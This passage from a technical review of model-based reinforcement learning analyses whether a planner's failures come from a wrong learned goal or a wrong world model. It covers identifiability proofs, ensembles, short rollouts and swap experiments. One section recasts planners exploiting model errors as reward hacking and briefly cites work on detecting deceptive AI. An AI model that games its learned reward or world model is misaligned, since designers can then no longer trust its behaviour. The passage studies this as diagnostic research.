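They explain this as overfitting. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the best policy doesn't depend on the transitions, provided no two actions tie. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible transition function, until almost every policy is. Errors in the estimated transitions can then lead the planner to choose a bad policy from a larger set, much as a planner is more likely to find an overrated plan when it compares more candidates.

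Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions, where the task's discount factor was 0.99. In one experiment, the planner knew the true rewards and had between 2 and 20 samples of each action in each state. As the planner's discount factor γ increased, the return under the estimated model kept rising, while the return in the true environment rose and then fell. The best γ was higher when the planner had more samples. Because the rewards were exact, the decline must have come from errors in the estimated transitions.

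That conclusion depends on the rewards being known. In another experiment, the planner estimated both rewards and transitions from 5 to 50 short recorded runs. The best γ again rose with the amount of data and stayed well below 0.99, but this result alone does not show which of the two estimates made long horizons perform worse.

The same pattern can appear even when the model and the reward are both correct. Jiang and colleagues also gave an accurate simulator to UCT, a tree-search planner that estimates the value of actions from sampled rollouts. On a standard benchmark task, UCT earned the highest return at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the budget rose from 5,000 to 100,000 rollouts per decision. With too few rollouts, deeper search led to worse decisions. A real return that falls as the horizon lengthens may therefore mean only that the search budget is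 too small.

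## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a wrong goal from a wrong world model

An agent stands at a junction in a maze. The left path ends in a pit and the right path ends at a small prize. The maze also contains a large prize, but neither path leads to it. The designers value the large prize at 10, the small prize at 1 and the pit at −10. Every time the agent starts from the junction, it turns left and falls into the pit.

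Suppose the agent collects these values one step after turning, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the world model wrongly predicts that the left path leads to the large prize, the planner scores left at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and right at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the world model correctly predicts the fall but the learned goal assigns the pit a value of 10, the scores are the same, so either error would explain the behaviour equally well.

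Both explanations predict a left turn every time, so watching the agent for longer doesn't help tell them apart. This assumes that the world model stays fixed, because retraining it after each fall would correct a wrong prediction but not a wrong goal.

Offering the agent the pit directly does help. Suppose the agent is at the edge of an open pit, its world model correctly predicts that a step forward means falling in, and it can either step forward or stand still, which is worth 0. With the intended goal, it scores the step at −9 and stands still, while with the pit-valuing goal it scores the step at 9 and falls in. The test only works if the prediction is right there, because an agent with the intended goal would also step in if its world model predicted a large prize at the bottom of every pit.

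### Turning a wrong world model into a wrong goal

The same ambiguity exists for every wrong world model. Let r be the intended reward, P the true transition function and P′ the wrong one that the agent plans with. Let V′ be the highest expected return from each state according to r and P′, and write P′V′ for the average of V′ over the next states that P′ predicts. The agent scores each action in each state as

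Q′ = r + γP′V′.

Adding and subtracting γPV′ gives

Q′ = [r + γ(P′ − P)V′] + γPV′.

The part in square brackets depends only on the state and the action, so it can serve as a reward function, r̃. Because V′ is the highest Q′ in each state, it satisfies the equation that defines the optimal value for reward r̃ and transition function P. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1. An agent with the wrong goal r̃ and a perfect world model therefore scores every action in every state the same way as an agent with the right goal and the wrong world model. The two agents act alike even if they sometimes choose lower-scoring actions at random, provided the probabilities depend only on the scores.

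At the junction, r̃ for turning left is 0 + 0.9 × (10 − (−10)) = 18, and everywhere else r̃ equals r. A planner with the true transitions scores the left turn at 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9, as before. Unlike the wrong goal that rewards reaching the pit, this one rewards turning left at this junction and still assigns the pit −10, so an agent with this goal would not enter an open pit.

Reading the planner's scores as well as watching its actions would not settle the matter. Both agents have an imagined return of 9 and a real return of −9. Zhu and colleagues give an exact formula for this gap, in which each step of the plan contributes

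r − r̂ + (P − P̂)V̂,

where the hats mark the learned reward, transitions and value. Their formula has no discount, so here the last term needs a factor of 0.9. For the wrong world model, the left turn contributes 0.9 × (−10 − 10) = −18 through the transitions. For the wrong goal it contributes 0 − 18 = −18 through the reward, so the gap is the same.

Recordings of the two agents in the same environment therefore have the same distribution, however many there are. A classifier given only the recordings must output "wrong goal" with the same probability for both agents, so if it is right about one 80% of the time, it is right about the other only 20% of the time. Only prior knowledge about which error is more likely can improve these odds.

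Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a broader result. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Their agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ sets how random its choices are. For any such policy π, known transitions P and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

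λ log π − γPv + v

makes π optimal and v its value function. Choosing the agent's own V′ for v gives back r + γ(P′ − P)V′. Choosing v = 0 leaves λ log π, which rewards each action simply according to how often the agent takes it. Under that reward, an agent with no interest in the future behaves exactly like one that plans far ahead.

Even when the transitions are known, behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. When the transitions are unknown too, much more is undetermined. In an environment with ten states and two actions, a policy has 10 independent probabilities, but the rewards, predicted transitions and discount factor that produced it come to about 200 numbers. Rawat and Rust use the same kind of count to show why behaviour alone cannot determine those numbers.

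### What breaks the tie

The correction γ(P′ − P)V′ makes an agent with a wrong goal behave like one with a wrong world model in one environment, on one task and at one search depth. Changing any of these can make the two agents behave differently. The table shows the choices of three agents that all turn left at the original junction.

| Test | Wrong world model | Goal that values the pit | Goal that values turning left |
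|---|---|---|---|
| Original junction | Left | Left | Left |
| Open pit, or stand still | Stands still | Steps in | Stands still |
| Large prize made worthless | Right | Left | Left |
| Left path now leads to empty floor, and every world model predicts this | Right | Right | Left |
| Search stops after one step | Tie | Tie | Left |

One test changes the task by making the large prize worthless. The agent with the wrong world model was turning left to reach that prize, so its score for left drops to 0 and it turns right. The other two agents were not predicting the large prize, so they do not change course. This is the only test in the table that separates the wrong world model from both wrong goals, but to design it, the tester has to guess which outcome the world model wrongly predicts.

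Rebuilding the left path changes the environment. This reveals the goal that rewards turning left, because that goal gives a reward of 18 for the turn wherever the path leads. The goal that rewards the pit stays hidden, because the rebuilt path has no pit.

The correction depends on search depth. If the planner searches H steps ahead and assigns no value to what comes after, the correction is γ(P′ − P) applied to the best return over the remaining H − 1 steps. At a depth of one, no steps remain, so the correction is zero. The planner then ranks actions by immediate reward alone, as it would with a discount factor of zero, so a goal error can still affect its choice but a transition error cannot. The safe horizon extends this result by degrees to longer plans.

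If an agent still shows a bad preference when it searches only one step ahead, the preference must therefore come from the goal. If the preference disappears, it could have come from either the goal or the world model, because the pit-valuing agent also needs to look two steps ahead before it reaches anything it values. The test also requires that the reward depend only on the current state and action, since a reward for arriving somewhere involves predicting where the agent will arrive. The planner must also leave out any learned value estimate at the end of its search, because otherwise the score would be r + γP′V and the transition error would affect it again.

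Cao and colleagues show that when the horizon is limited, the way the policy changes as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to an added constant. This holds if the reward stays the same throughout, the transitions and the final value are known, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states. If the reward may change from one time step to the next, the ambiguity remains.

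### Restating exploitation as reward hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for every pair of policies that a world model ranks in the wrong order, some wrong reward function reverses the same two policies with the true transitions. So every case of model exploitation can be restated as a case of reward hacking.

The construction uses discounted visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The new reward is the visit counts of the policy that wrongly scores higher in the world model, minus those of the better policy, both computed in the true environment. In the maze, this gives +1 for turning left, +0.9 for being in the pit, −1 for turning right and −0.9 for being at the small prize. Going left then earns 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, and going right earns −1.81. In general, the first policy's return exceeds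 the second's by the sum of the squared differences in their visit counts. That sum is positive because policies with different true returns cannot have identical visit counts.

This result guarantees only that the new reward reverses this one pair, so it is weaker than the identity above, which reproduces the score of every action. Both results show that a suitable wrong goal exists, but not that training would be likely to produce it.

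A wrong reward can rank policies in a way that no wrong world model could. Suppose the intended reward is 1 each time a robot uses its left gripper, but the learned reward is 1 each time it uses its right gripper. The intended reward ranks a policy that always uses the left gripper above one that always uses the right, and the learned reward reverses that ranking. No wrong world model could reverse it, because neither policy's return depends on what the gripper does to the world.

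The asymmetry arises partly because a reward can be any number, while transition probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A wrong world model can therefore change an action's score by only a limited amount. Suppose turning right in the maze also gave an immediate reward of 20, and the agent still turned left. Since no outcome in the maze is worth more than 10 or less than −10, left would score at most 9 under the intended goal and right at least 20 − 9 = 11, whatever the world model predicted. So if the planner picks the highest-scoring action, its goal must be wrong.

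### Records of failure and untried actions

Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem about a similar question: whether a failure came from the agent's decision rule or from the world model it relied on. They imagine keeping the decision rule the same but replacing the learned world model with the true world. Any loss that remains is due to the decision rule. The rest of the original loss is due to the world model, and it can be negative if a wrong prediction happens to help a poor rule.

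The proof uses an example that amounts to choosing one of three buttons. The red button never works, the blue button always gives a reward of 1, and the green button gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability q. The world model predicts that no button works. The decision rule is limited to red and green, and picks red in a tie. The agent therefore presses red every time and gets no reward, when it could have got 1 by pressing blue.

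With a correct world model, the rule would press green and earn q on average. The world model is therefore responsible for q of the loss, and the rule, which excludes blue, is responsible for 1 − q. But the record contains only presses of the red button, which fail just as the world model predicts. The record is the same whether q is 0 or 1, so any estimate of the rule's share must have an expected error of at least ½ in one of these cases. Always guessing ½ achieves this bound. More recordings don't lower it, and neither does knowing the decision rule and the world model completely.

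Pressing the green button repeatedly would reveal q. Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of intervention in 400 paired constructions, built from environments with 16 states and four actions. Both members of each pair had the same learned model and the same record, but they differed in the result of one action that the record did not include. Attribution accuracy rose from 50.25%, or chance level, without targeted evidence to 100% with the largest amount. The average error in the estimated size of the world model's effect fell from 0.0900 to 0.0189.

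This is analogous to the problem of separating goals from world models, but it is not a theorem about that problem. The paper's world model includes the reward function, so a wrong reward counts as a fault in the world model. In one example, the only error is a tiny positive reward where the true reward is zero. This error triggers an unstable decision rule, and the paper attributes the entire loss to the world model. The rewards in the 400 constructions were known and correct, so the experiment contained no goal errors. The conclusion extends to goals only because of the identity for r̃.

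Interventions can also take many trials. The paper gives a bound for estimating the two shares by running the deployed policy, the policy that the rule would choose with the true world, and a near-optimal reference policy. With returns between 0 and 1, running each for 1,000 episodes is enough to estimate the world model's effect to within about 0.10 with 95% confidence. The method requires access to the true world during planning, which is rarely available outside a simulator. The number of trials needed to tell whether an action is slightly better or worse than an alternative grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many trials.

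Zhu and colleagues propose a practical rule that doesn't require deciding whether the goal or the world model is wrong. It accepts a plan only if the plan's imagined advantage over a reference plan exceeds a bound on the combined effect of model error and sampling noise. In 11,520 simulated decisions, accepting every plan with a positive imagined advantage did harm in 5.10% of cases, and the rule reduced this to 0.30%.

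They also tried a version in which a language model served as the world model and proposed changes to another model's software commands. With Llama-3.1-8B issuing the commands, average success on three benchmarks was 63.46% with no changes, 50.81% with every proposed change and 91.62% with only the changes the rule accepted. The rule might reject a change because of a bad prediction, a bad score or too little evidence, so these gains don't show which part was at fault.

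### When the planner is unknown too

So far the planner has been a known procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because they wanted to learn what people want from what they do, and people plan badly in systematic ways. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy. This makes false beliefs about the world part of the planner, so the maze agent could have the intended goal and a planner that mispredicts the left path, or the pit-valuing goal and an accurate planner.

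Their first theorem is that every policy is compatible with every reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward together, and any such program already contains enough information to produce the policy. Given the policy, it takes little extra code to add a planner that ignores its reward, or to add a planner that looks only at immediate reward and a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

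Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. A planner that maximises a reward produces the same policy as one that minimises the negative of that reward, and the second program is only slightly longer. In the maze, an agent that seeks the pit behaves like one that reliably chooses the outcome it considers worst and considers the pit the worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the empty ones, and they support this with evidence about people. For instance, a full account of a person's planning would have to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what that person will pay for chocolate or wine. This part of the argument is weaker for a robot whose engineers wrote its planner, since they can read the code and rule out a planner that minimises its score. It applies better to a trained network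 that may do some search of its own. For such systems, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which set the system really has.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that watching an agent in many tasks may not remove the ambiguity. If the planner can be any function, it may respond to each new task in an unrelated way. The maze tests avoid this problem by assuming that the agent maximises its score and keeps the same world model when the task changes.

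### What interventions and mild assumptions recover

Assumptions of this sort help a great deal, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones will be sufficient, given enough data. If the goal is known, behaviour can reveal the world model. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. By also restricting the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. *Math for AI safety* presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent's world model can be recovered from its behaviour under a family of interventions when its goal is known.

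 The introductory example in *Math for AI safety* (2026) is an agent that chooses between two treatments.

If the world model is known, behaviour can reveal the goal. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's predictions match the true probabilities. Under this assumption, Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors, determines its reward up to an added constant. The two settings must differ enough in how actions affect future states. If they are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the policy can become large errors in the recovered reward.

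An experimenter who can choose the environments can narrow down the reward more efficiently. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a simple algorithm for selecting a limited number of environments that together reveal nearly as much about the reward as possible. What remains unknown is harmless. For example, the scale of the reward stays unknown, but doubling every reward changes no decision.

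These results on recovering goals assume that the agent predicts correctly in every environment, but a failure puts that assumption in doubt. If the agent's world model could be wrong in a different way in each environment, a new environment with ten states and two actions would add 10 observed action probabilities and up to 180 unknown transition probabilities. A new task in the old environment also adds 10 observed action probabilities, but it adds no unknown transition probabilities if the agent keeps the same world model. Varying the task can therefore help to infer beliefs and goals together.

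## What the success of ensembles and short rollouts shows

Testing an agent on carefully varied tasks takes planning, so engineers more often turn to the standard remedies of training several world models instead of one or shortening the rollouts. Both often raise the real return, but that is weak evidence that the world model was at fault, because both can also limit the damage from a wrong goal and both affect the value estimate.

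### How an ensemble limits exploitation

An ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task from the same recorded data but differ in their random starting weights, the order in which they receive the data, or which records they receive. Their predictions nearly agree where data are plentiful, but each network extrapolates in its own way where data are scarce, so a plan that exploits one network's mistake usually fails in the others' predictions.

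Suppose the robot arm has five world models and few recordings of fast pushes. One model predicts that a fast push leaves the cup upright on the mark, and the other four predict that the cup topples. All five give a slow push an 80% chance of success. A planner using only the first model would score the fast push at 1 and the slow push at 0.8, and choose the fast one. Averaging over all five models lowers the fast push's score to 0.2, so the planner would choose the slow push.

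When a policy trains inside the model, the program often samples networks instead of averaging their scores. It may pick one network at random for each rollout, so that the fast push earns a reward in only a fifth of them. Or it may pick again at every step, which makes it hard for a policy to rely on a series of errors by one network. A harsher method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score. The five scores for the fast push (1, 0, 0, 0 and 0) have a standard deviation of 0.4, so a penalty of one standard deviation lowers its average from 0.2 to −0.2. The slow push loses nothing because the networks agree on its score.

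### PETS and ME-TRPO

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that uses an ensemble of five networks. Each network predicts a normal distribution over next states rather than a single state. The planner simulates each candidate action sequence 20 times, divides these rollouts among the networks and averages the rewards. On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a leading method that uses no world model.

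Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of world model. From best to worst overall, they were an ensemble of networks that each predict a distribution, a single network that predicts a distribution, an ensemble of networks that each predict one state, and a single network that predicts one state. Random spread in the predictions therefore seems to have helped at least as much as disagreement between networks. Lutter and colleagues suggest that their stochastic networks are harder to exploit, even when the environment is deterministic, because the networks cannot reduce the predicted spread below a set minimum. Raising the temperature in the Doom dream had a similar effect.

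In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained policies inside the learned model using ME-TRPO. With a single network on a swimming task, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell. They then compared 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks and found that performance improved as they added more, most clearly on the harder half-cheetah and ant tasks. The reward function was known, so the false gains with one network came from world-model error. The known reward supports this conclusion more than the ensemble's success does.

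Picking a random network at every step was the most robust way to combine the networks. Using the mean or median of the predicted states did not stop the policy from overfitting, and on half-cheetah the policy's performance fell late in training. Averaging states is different from averaging scores. If one network predicts an upright cup and four predict a toppled one, the average state is a cup leaning at an impossible angle, which does not show that the networks disagreed.

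ME-TRPO also uses the ensemble to decide when to stop updating the policy and collect new real data. After every five updates, it checks what share of the networks predict an improvement, and it stops if that share stays below 70%. When Kurutach and colleagues used the true return for this check instead, the results were worse. They attribute this to excessive caution, which limited exploration and left the world model poorly trained. Preventing every false gain can therefore lead to worse results.

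### When the networks share a mistake

An ensemble can average away only the errors that differ between its members. Suppose each network's error in scoring a plan has a shared part with standard deviation c and an independent part with standard deviation d. The average over M networks then has an error with standard deviation

√(c² + d²/M).

With c = 3 and d = 4, this is 5 for one network, 3.5 for five and 3.1 for twenty, and it never falls below 3. If the planner chooses among 100 equally good plans, using five networks instead of one reduces the average overestimate from 12.5 points to 8.8, but adding more networks can't bring it below 7.5. A disagreement penalty doesn't reduce the remaining overestimate, because it comes from errors the networks share.

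Networks in an ensemble often make the same errors because they were trained on the same data. If no recorded push toppled the cup, all five networks may predict that it stays upright. A common network design or training objective can also cause shared errors.

Lutter and colleagues also varied the number of networks on their five control tasks. For networks that predict a single state, using an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task but added at most 20% on the others. Networks that predict distributions gained more, but for both kinds, ensembles of more than five networks added little. The planner could still exploit an ensemble on the ball-in-cup and humanoid tasks, and every version failed on the humanoid. Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not sufficient to prevent exploitation.

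The world model was at fault in those cases, yet an ensemble of world models did not fix the problem. The networks may have shared the same errors, but the experiment did not measure how far they agreed on the exploited plans. The ranking that Chua and colleagues found may also not hold in general. Lutter and colleagues trained networks that predict a single state on their prediction errors over several steps instead of one, and these networks did as well as those that predict distributions, or better.

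### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) combined an ensemble with short rollouts in a method called MBPO. Seven networks learn to predict the next state and the reward. The program picks a state the agent visited in the real environment, lets the current policy act in the model for k steps and stores the result. It does this 400 times for every real step, then trains the policy and the value estimate on the stored steps. Because rollouts can start from any state in a recorded episode, the agent can learn about the end of a 1,000-step task without the model having to predict 1,000 steps in a row.

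*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the recorded data both train the world model and supply the starting states for rollouts. Because the training data determine where the model is accurate, each rollout begins where the model has data, but it may drift away from that data as it gets longer.

Janner and colleagues derive a bound that shows the trade-off in choosing k. Let ε_π measure how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the world model's error in states that the current policy reaches. With rewards of at most R, their bound on how far the real return can fall below the return of the branched rollouts simplifies to

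(2R/(1 − γ)) × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m].

The first term in the brackets is there because the starting states come from an older policy, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The second is world-model error, which accumulates. Adding a step to a rollout of length k reduces the first term by γᵏε_π and increases the second by ε_m, so it helps only while γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

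Designers know the model's error only under the old policy, so a more cautious version of the bound replaces ε_m with that error plus 2ε_π. Each model step then adds more error to the bound than it can remove, so the best rollout length is always zero. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring its error under new policies. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

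Janner and colleagues used one-step rollouts throughout on some tasks. On others they increased the length during training, from 1 to 15 steps on a hopping task and from 1 to 25 on two more. On the ant task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On the hopping task, one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Predicted and real returns on that task were highly correlated, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Janner and colleagues suggest that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. But the networks predicted both the next state and the reward, so we can't tell from MBPO's success which prediction the short rollouts protected from exploitation.

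A later failure of MBPO involved its predictions of both states and rewards. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems, it did no better than a random initial policy. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studied the failure with one-step rollouts, so errors that accumulate over a rollout could not explain it. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the networks predicted rewards near zero, although many recorded rewards were much higher. The networks learned states and rewards together, on different scales, which suppressed the learning of rewards. Adding networks could not help, because they all had the same training objective.

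Putting the training targets on a common scale nearly eliminated the reward error. The networks also predicted the change in state rather than the next state, which made their predictions on this task very uncertain. Correcting only one of these problems left returns low, but correcting both let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks. Two related methods that use uncertainty to filter, penalise or reject imagined data also failed on the standing task until the researchers made the same corrections.

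The reward error here made the agent too pessimistic, so this was not exploitation. The case still helps with diagnosis because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil identified the error by comparing predicted rewards with recorded ones. The correction's success would have been less informative on its own, because rescaling the targets changed how the networks learned both states and rewards.

### Long rollouts without penalties

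Shortening a rollout gives more weight to the value estimate at its end. If every step earns the same reward and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the value estimate supplies 99% of a plan's score after a one-step rollout, 86% after 15 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. A shorter rollout can therefore reduce world-model error and still make the score less accurate if the value estimate is poor.

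Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found this effect when learning from fixed datasets, in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method uses 100 networks and no disagreement penalty, and its rollouts commonly run for 64 to 512 steps. A rollout normally continues until the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. With this rule, the method scored an average of 80.1 on 12 simulated walking, running and hopping datasets. Stopping at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement made the rollouts shorter and reduced the score to 45.1, and stopping at the 90th reduced it to 22.5. In the runs that collapsed, the estimated values were far higher than the returns the agent achieved.

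The long rollouts depended on other parts of the design. In one test, predictions diverged after about ten steps without the normalisation that limits how much the predicted state can change at once. Reducing the ensemble to five networks lowered the average score from 80.1 to 65.9. The method also had a lower average score than the best competing method in each of four benchmark groups, narrowly on the locomotion tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and by a wide margin on mazes (28.8 against 64.9). Long rollouts can therefore work without penalties, but they are not generally better.

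A cutoff of this kind works only if disagreement is a good guide to error. One way to check an uncertainty estimate is to test whether its 90% ranges contain the true result 90% of the time. Conformal methods, which *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) examines for fixed world models, set such ranges using errors on held-out data. But ranges that are right for recorded actions may be too narrow for actions that a planner chose because the model predicted good results.

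Most methods that learn from fixed data are more pessimistic and penalise unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a choice between two levers. The data cover only one lever, which gives a reward half the time. An ensemble of reward models disagreed about ten times as much on the other lever, so a large penalty kept the agent on the familiar lever even when the other gave more reward. Adding a small penalty to their full method barely changed the average locomotion score, while the largest penalty reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. Yet on one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Such gains do not necessarily come from countering errors in the world model, since some penalty methods fail even with the true dynamics.

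### Inferring the cause from the remedy

PETS and ME-TRPO used a known reward, so their ensembles could not have helped by correcting a learned goal. When the reward is also learned, an ensemble could help in that way, because averaging reward models reduces their independent errors, just as averaging world models reduces independent prediction errors. In MBPO and the method of Ni and colleagues, each network predicts both the next state and the reward, so the ensemble covers both.

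The success of short rollouts is ambiguous for a similar reason. Short rollouts keep the agent close to recorded states, where a learned goal, like the world model, is likely to be more accurate. Suppose the robot's learned goal scores ordinary cup positions correctly but overrates strange ones. Short rollouts would then improve the robot's behaviour even if the world model were perfect, because fewer of them would reach the strange positions.

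An ensemble can also help by changing the value estimate. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) compared versions of MBPO on a humanoid task. Seven networks that predict distributions led to much better performance than one network that predicts a single state, although their average prediction errors were similar. The value estimate trained with the ensemble was smoother: it changed less when the state changed slightly. If a world model misplaces a cup by 2 millimetres, the score is wrong by 6 points when the value changes by 3 points per millimetre, but by only 2 points when it changes by 1 point per millimetre.

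The paper proposes that training on the ensemble's varied predictions smooths the value estimate. To test this, the researchers replaced the ensemble with a single network and smoothed the value estimate directly. This did better than the ensemble across five simulated tasks. The result shows that an ensemble's benefit need not come from more accurate predictions. It doesn't rule out the world model as a source of failure, because smoothing works by limiting the harm from the model's errors.

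### An ensemble over one part

A sharper test would use an ensemble for either the world model or the learned goal, keep a single network for the other, and leave the rollout length and value estimate unchanged. The table applies this test to the earlier example, in which a planner chooses among 100 equally good plans using a learned goal with errors of size 3 and a world model with errors of size 4. Each ensemble averages the scores of five members, whose errors are independent except in the last row.

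| Ensemble | Size of combined error | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Learned goal only | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| World model only | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Both | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| World model only, all members make the same errors | 5.0 | 12.5 |

If the ensemble members' errors are independent, using an ensemble for the less accurate part gives the larger improvement. A failed remedy tells us less. In the last row, the world model is the larger source of error, but an ensemble of world models changes nothing because its members share all their errors.

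An improvement from using an ensemble of world models can mislead, because varied predictions can hide a mistake in the goal. Suppose the learned goal correctly gives 5 points for a cup on the mark, but wrongly gives 10 for one exact spot beside it that is really worth nothing. With a single accurate world model, the planner can aim for that spot. With five world models whose predictions differ by a few millimetres, perhaps only one predicts that the cup will land there. The plan's average score falls to 2, so the planner chooses the mark instead, and the ensemble has corrected behaviour that the wrong goal caused.

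To test whether an ensemble helps only by blurring predictions, an experimenter could add random noise to a single world model's predictions, with about the same spread as the ensemble's disagreement. If the noise helps as much as the ensemble does, blurring may explain the whole improvement. If the ensemble helps clearly more, there is stronger evidence that the world model was wrong.

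## Replacing one learned part with the true one

Ensembles and short rollouts limit the damage from a learned part's errors but don't remove them. In a simulator, an experimenter can remove them by replacing the learned part with the true one, then run the same planner again. If the real return rises sharply, that part's errors caused at least some of the loss. If it doesn't rise, a single swap often can't identify the cause, because the result also depends on the other parts.

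### The two-by-two design

The full experiment runs the planner with all four combinations of a learned or true world model and a learned or true goal. The starting positions, search budget, horizon and random seeds stay the same. The program supplies the true world model by running each candidate plan in a copy of the simulator, then scores the outcome with the goal being tested. It supplies the true goal by scoring each outcome with the designers' rule, such as whether the cup stands upright on the mark.

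This table gives invented success rates for the robot arm:

| Invented example A | Learned goal | True goal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | 20% | 85% |
| True world model | 25% | 95% |

Correcting the goal adds 65 points with the learned world model and 70 with the true one. Correcting the world model adds 5 points with the learned goal and 10 with the true one. The learned goal therefore causes most of the failures, whichever part the experimenter corrects first. The remaining 5% failure rate must have another cause, perhaps a small search budget or a poor value estimate.

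An experimenter who corrected only the world model would see success rise from 20% to 25%. That would show that better predictions alone are not enough, but not whether the remaining failures came from a bad goal or a weak search.

A second invented example is harder to interpret:

| Invented example B | Learned goal | True goal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | 60% | 40% |
| True world model | 35% | 95% |

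Here either correction alone makes the robot worse, and the two together make it much better. A misaligned camera could produce this pattern. Suppose the world model predicts that every cup will stop 2 centimetres left of where it really stops, and the learned goal also places the mark 2 centimetres too far left. The planner picks a push whose predicted stopping point matches the learned mark, and the cup lands on the real mark. Correcting only the world model makes the cup stop 2 centimetres too far left, and correcting only the goal makes it stop 2 centimetres too far right.

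The interaction between the two errors is the difference that one correction makes to the value of the other:

interaction = (both true) − (only world model true) − (only goal true) + (both learned).

The interaction is 95 − 25 − 85 + 20 = 5 points in example A and 95 − 35 − 40 + 60 = 80 points in example B. It makes sense to say how much of the loss each part caused when the interaction is small, but when it is large, the answer depends on which part is corrected first. In example B, substituting the true world model loses 25 points if done first and gains 55 if done second. Zhu and colleagues' decomposition always replaces the world model first, a convention that avoids this ambiguity.

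### A planner with good predictions and a bad distance

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) replaced only the goal, using LeWorldModel, which compresses each image into a latent state of 192 numbers and predicts the next one. In the TwoRoom task, a dot must go through a doorway to reach another room. The planner refines 300 candidate action sequences over 30 rounds, looking 25 steps ahead. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a picture of the goal.

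The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. To test whether accumulating prediction errors explained the drop, Singh ran the world model along recorded actions and compared its predictions with the latent states of the real frames. After 25 steps, the farthest the planner ever looked ahead, the model's error was 9.0% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. After 75 steps, it was only 18.9%.

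The goal distance did much worse. Singh encoded images of the dot at thousands of pairs of positions and compared each pair's latent distance with its real distance. The average latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 for those 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore improve a plan's score. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

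The latent states did contain the dot's position, since a linear formula could recover it with an average error of 1.7 units. Singh froze the world model and changed only how the planner measured distance. Success on the far goals rose from 26% to 88% when the planner used the distance between recovered positions, and to 98% when it used a small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two recorded frames. The step estimate probably did better because it accounted for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, its estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them.

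The accuracy check used recorded actions, but a planner can find actions for which the predictions are much worse, as Lutter and colleagues' planner did with the ball and cup. The swap largely answers this concern, because the planner succeeded in 98% of episodes with the same frozen world model. In the main comparison, the planner with the new distance reached 37 goals that it had missed with the old distance, and failed at only one that it had reached before, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement in TwoRoom. Singh tested only this simple environment, with 50 episodes per comparison and one training run per world model, so the results don't show how often other systems have the same fault.

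Whether the planner had a wrong goal is also debatable. The original distance was zero at the goal and ranked nearby positions well, but far from the goal it was a poor measure of the number of steps remaining, which a value estimate is supposed to capture. That number depends on the wall as well as the destination, so the improved distance contains information about the world. The swap traced the loss to the scoring function, but it doesn't show that the planner was heading for the wrong destination.

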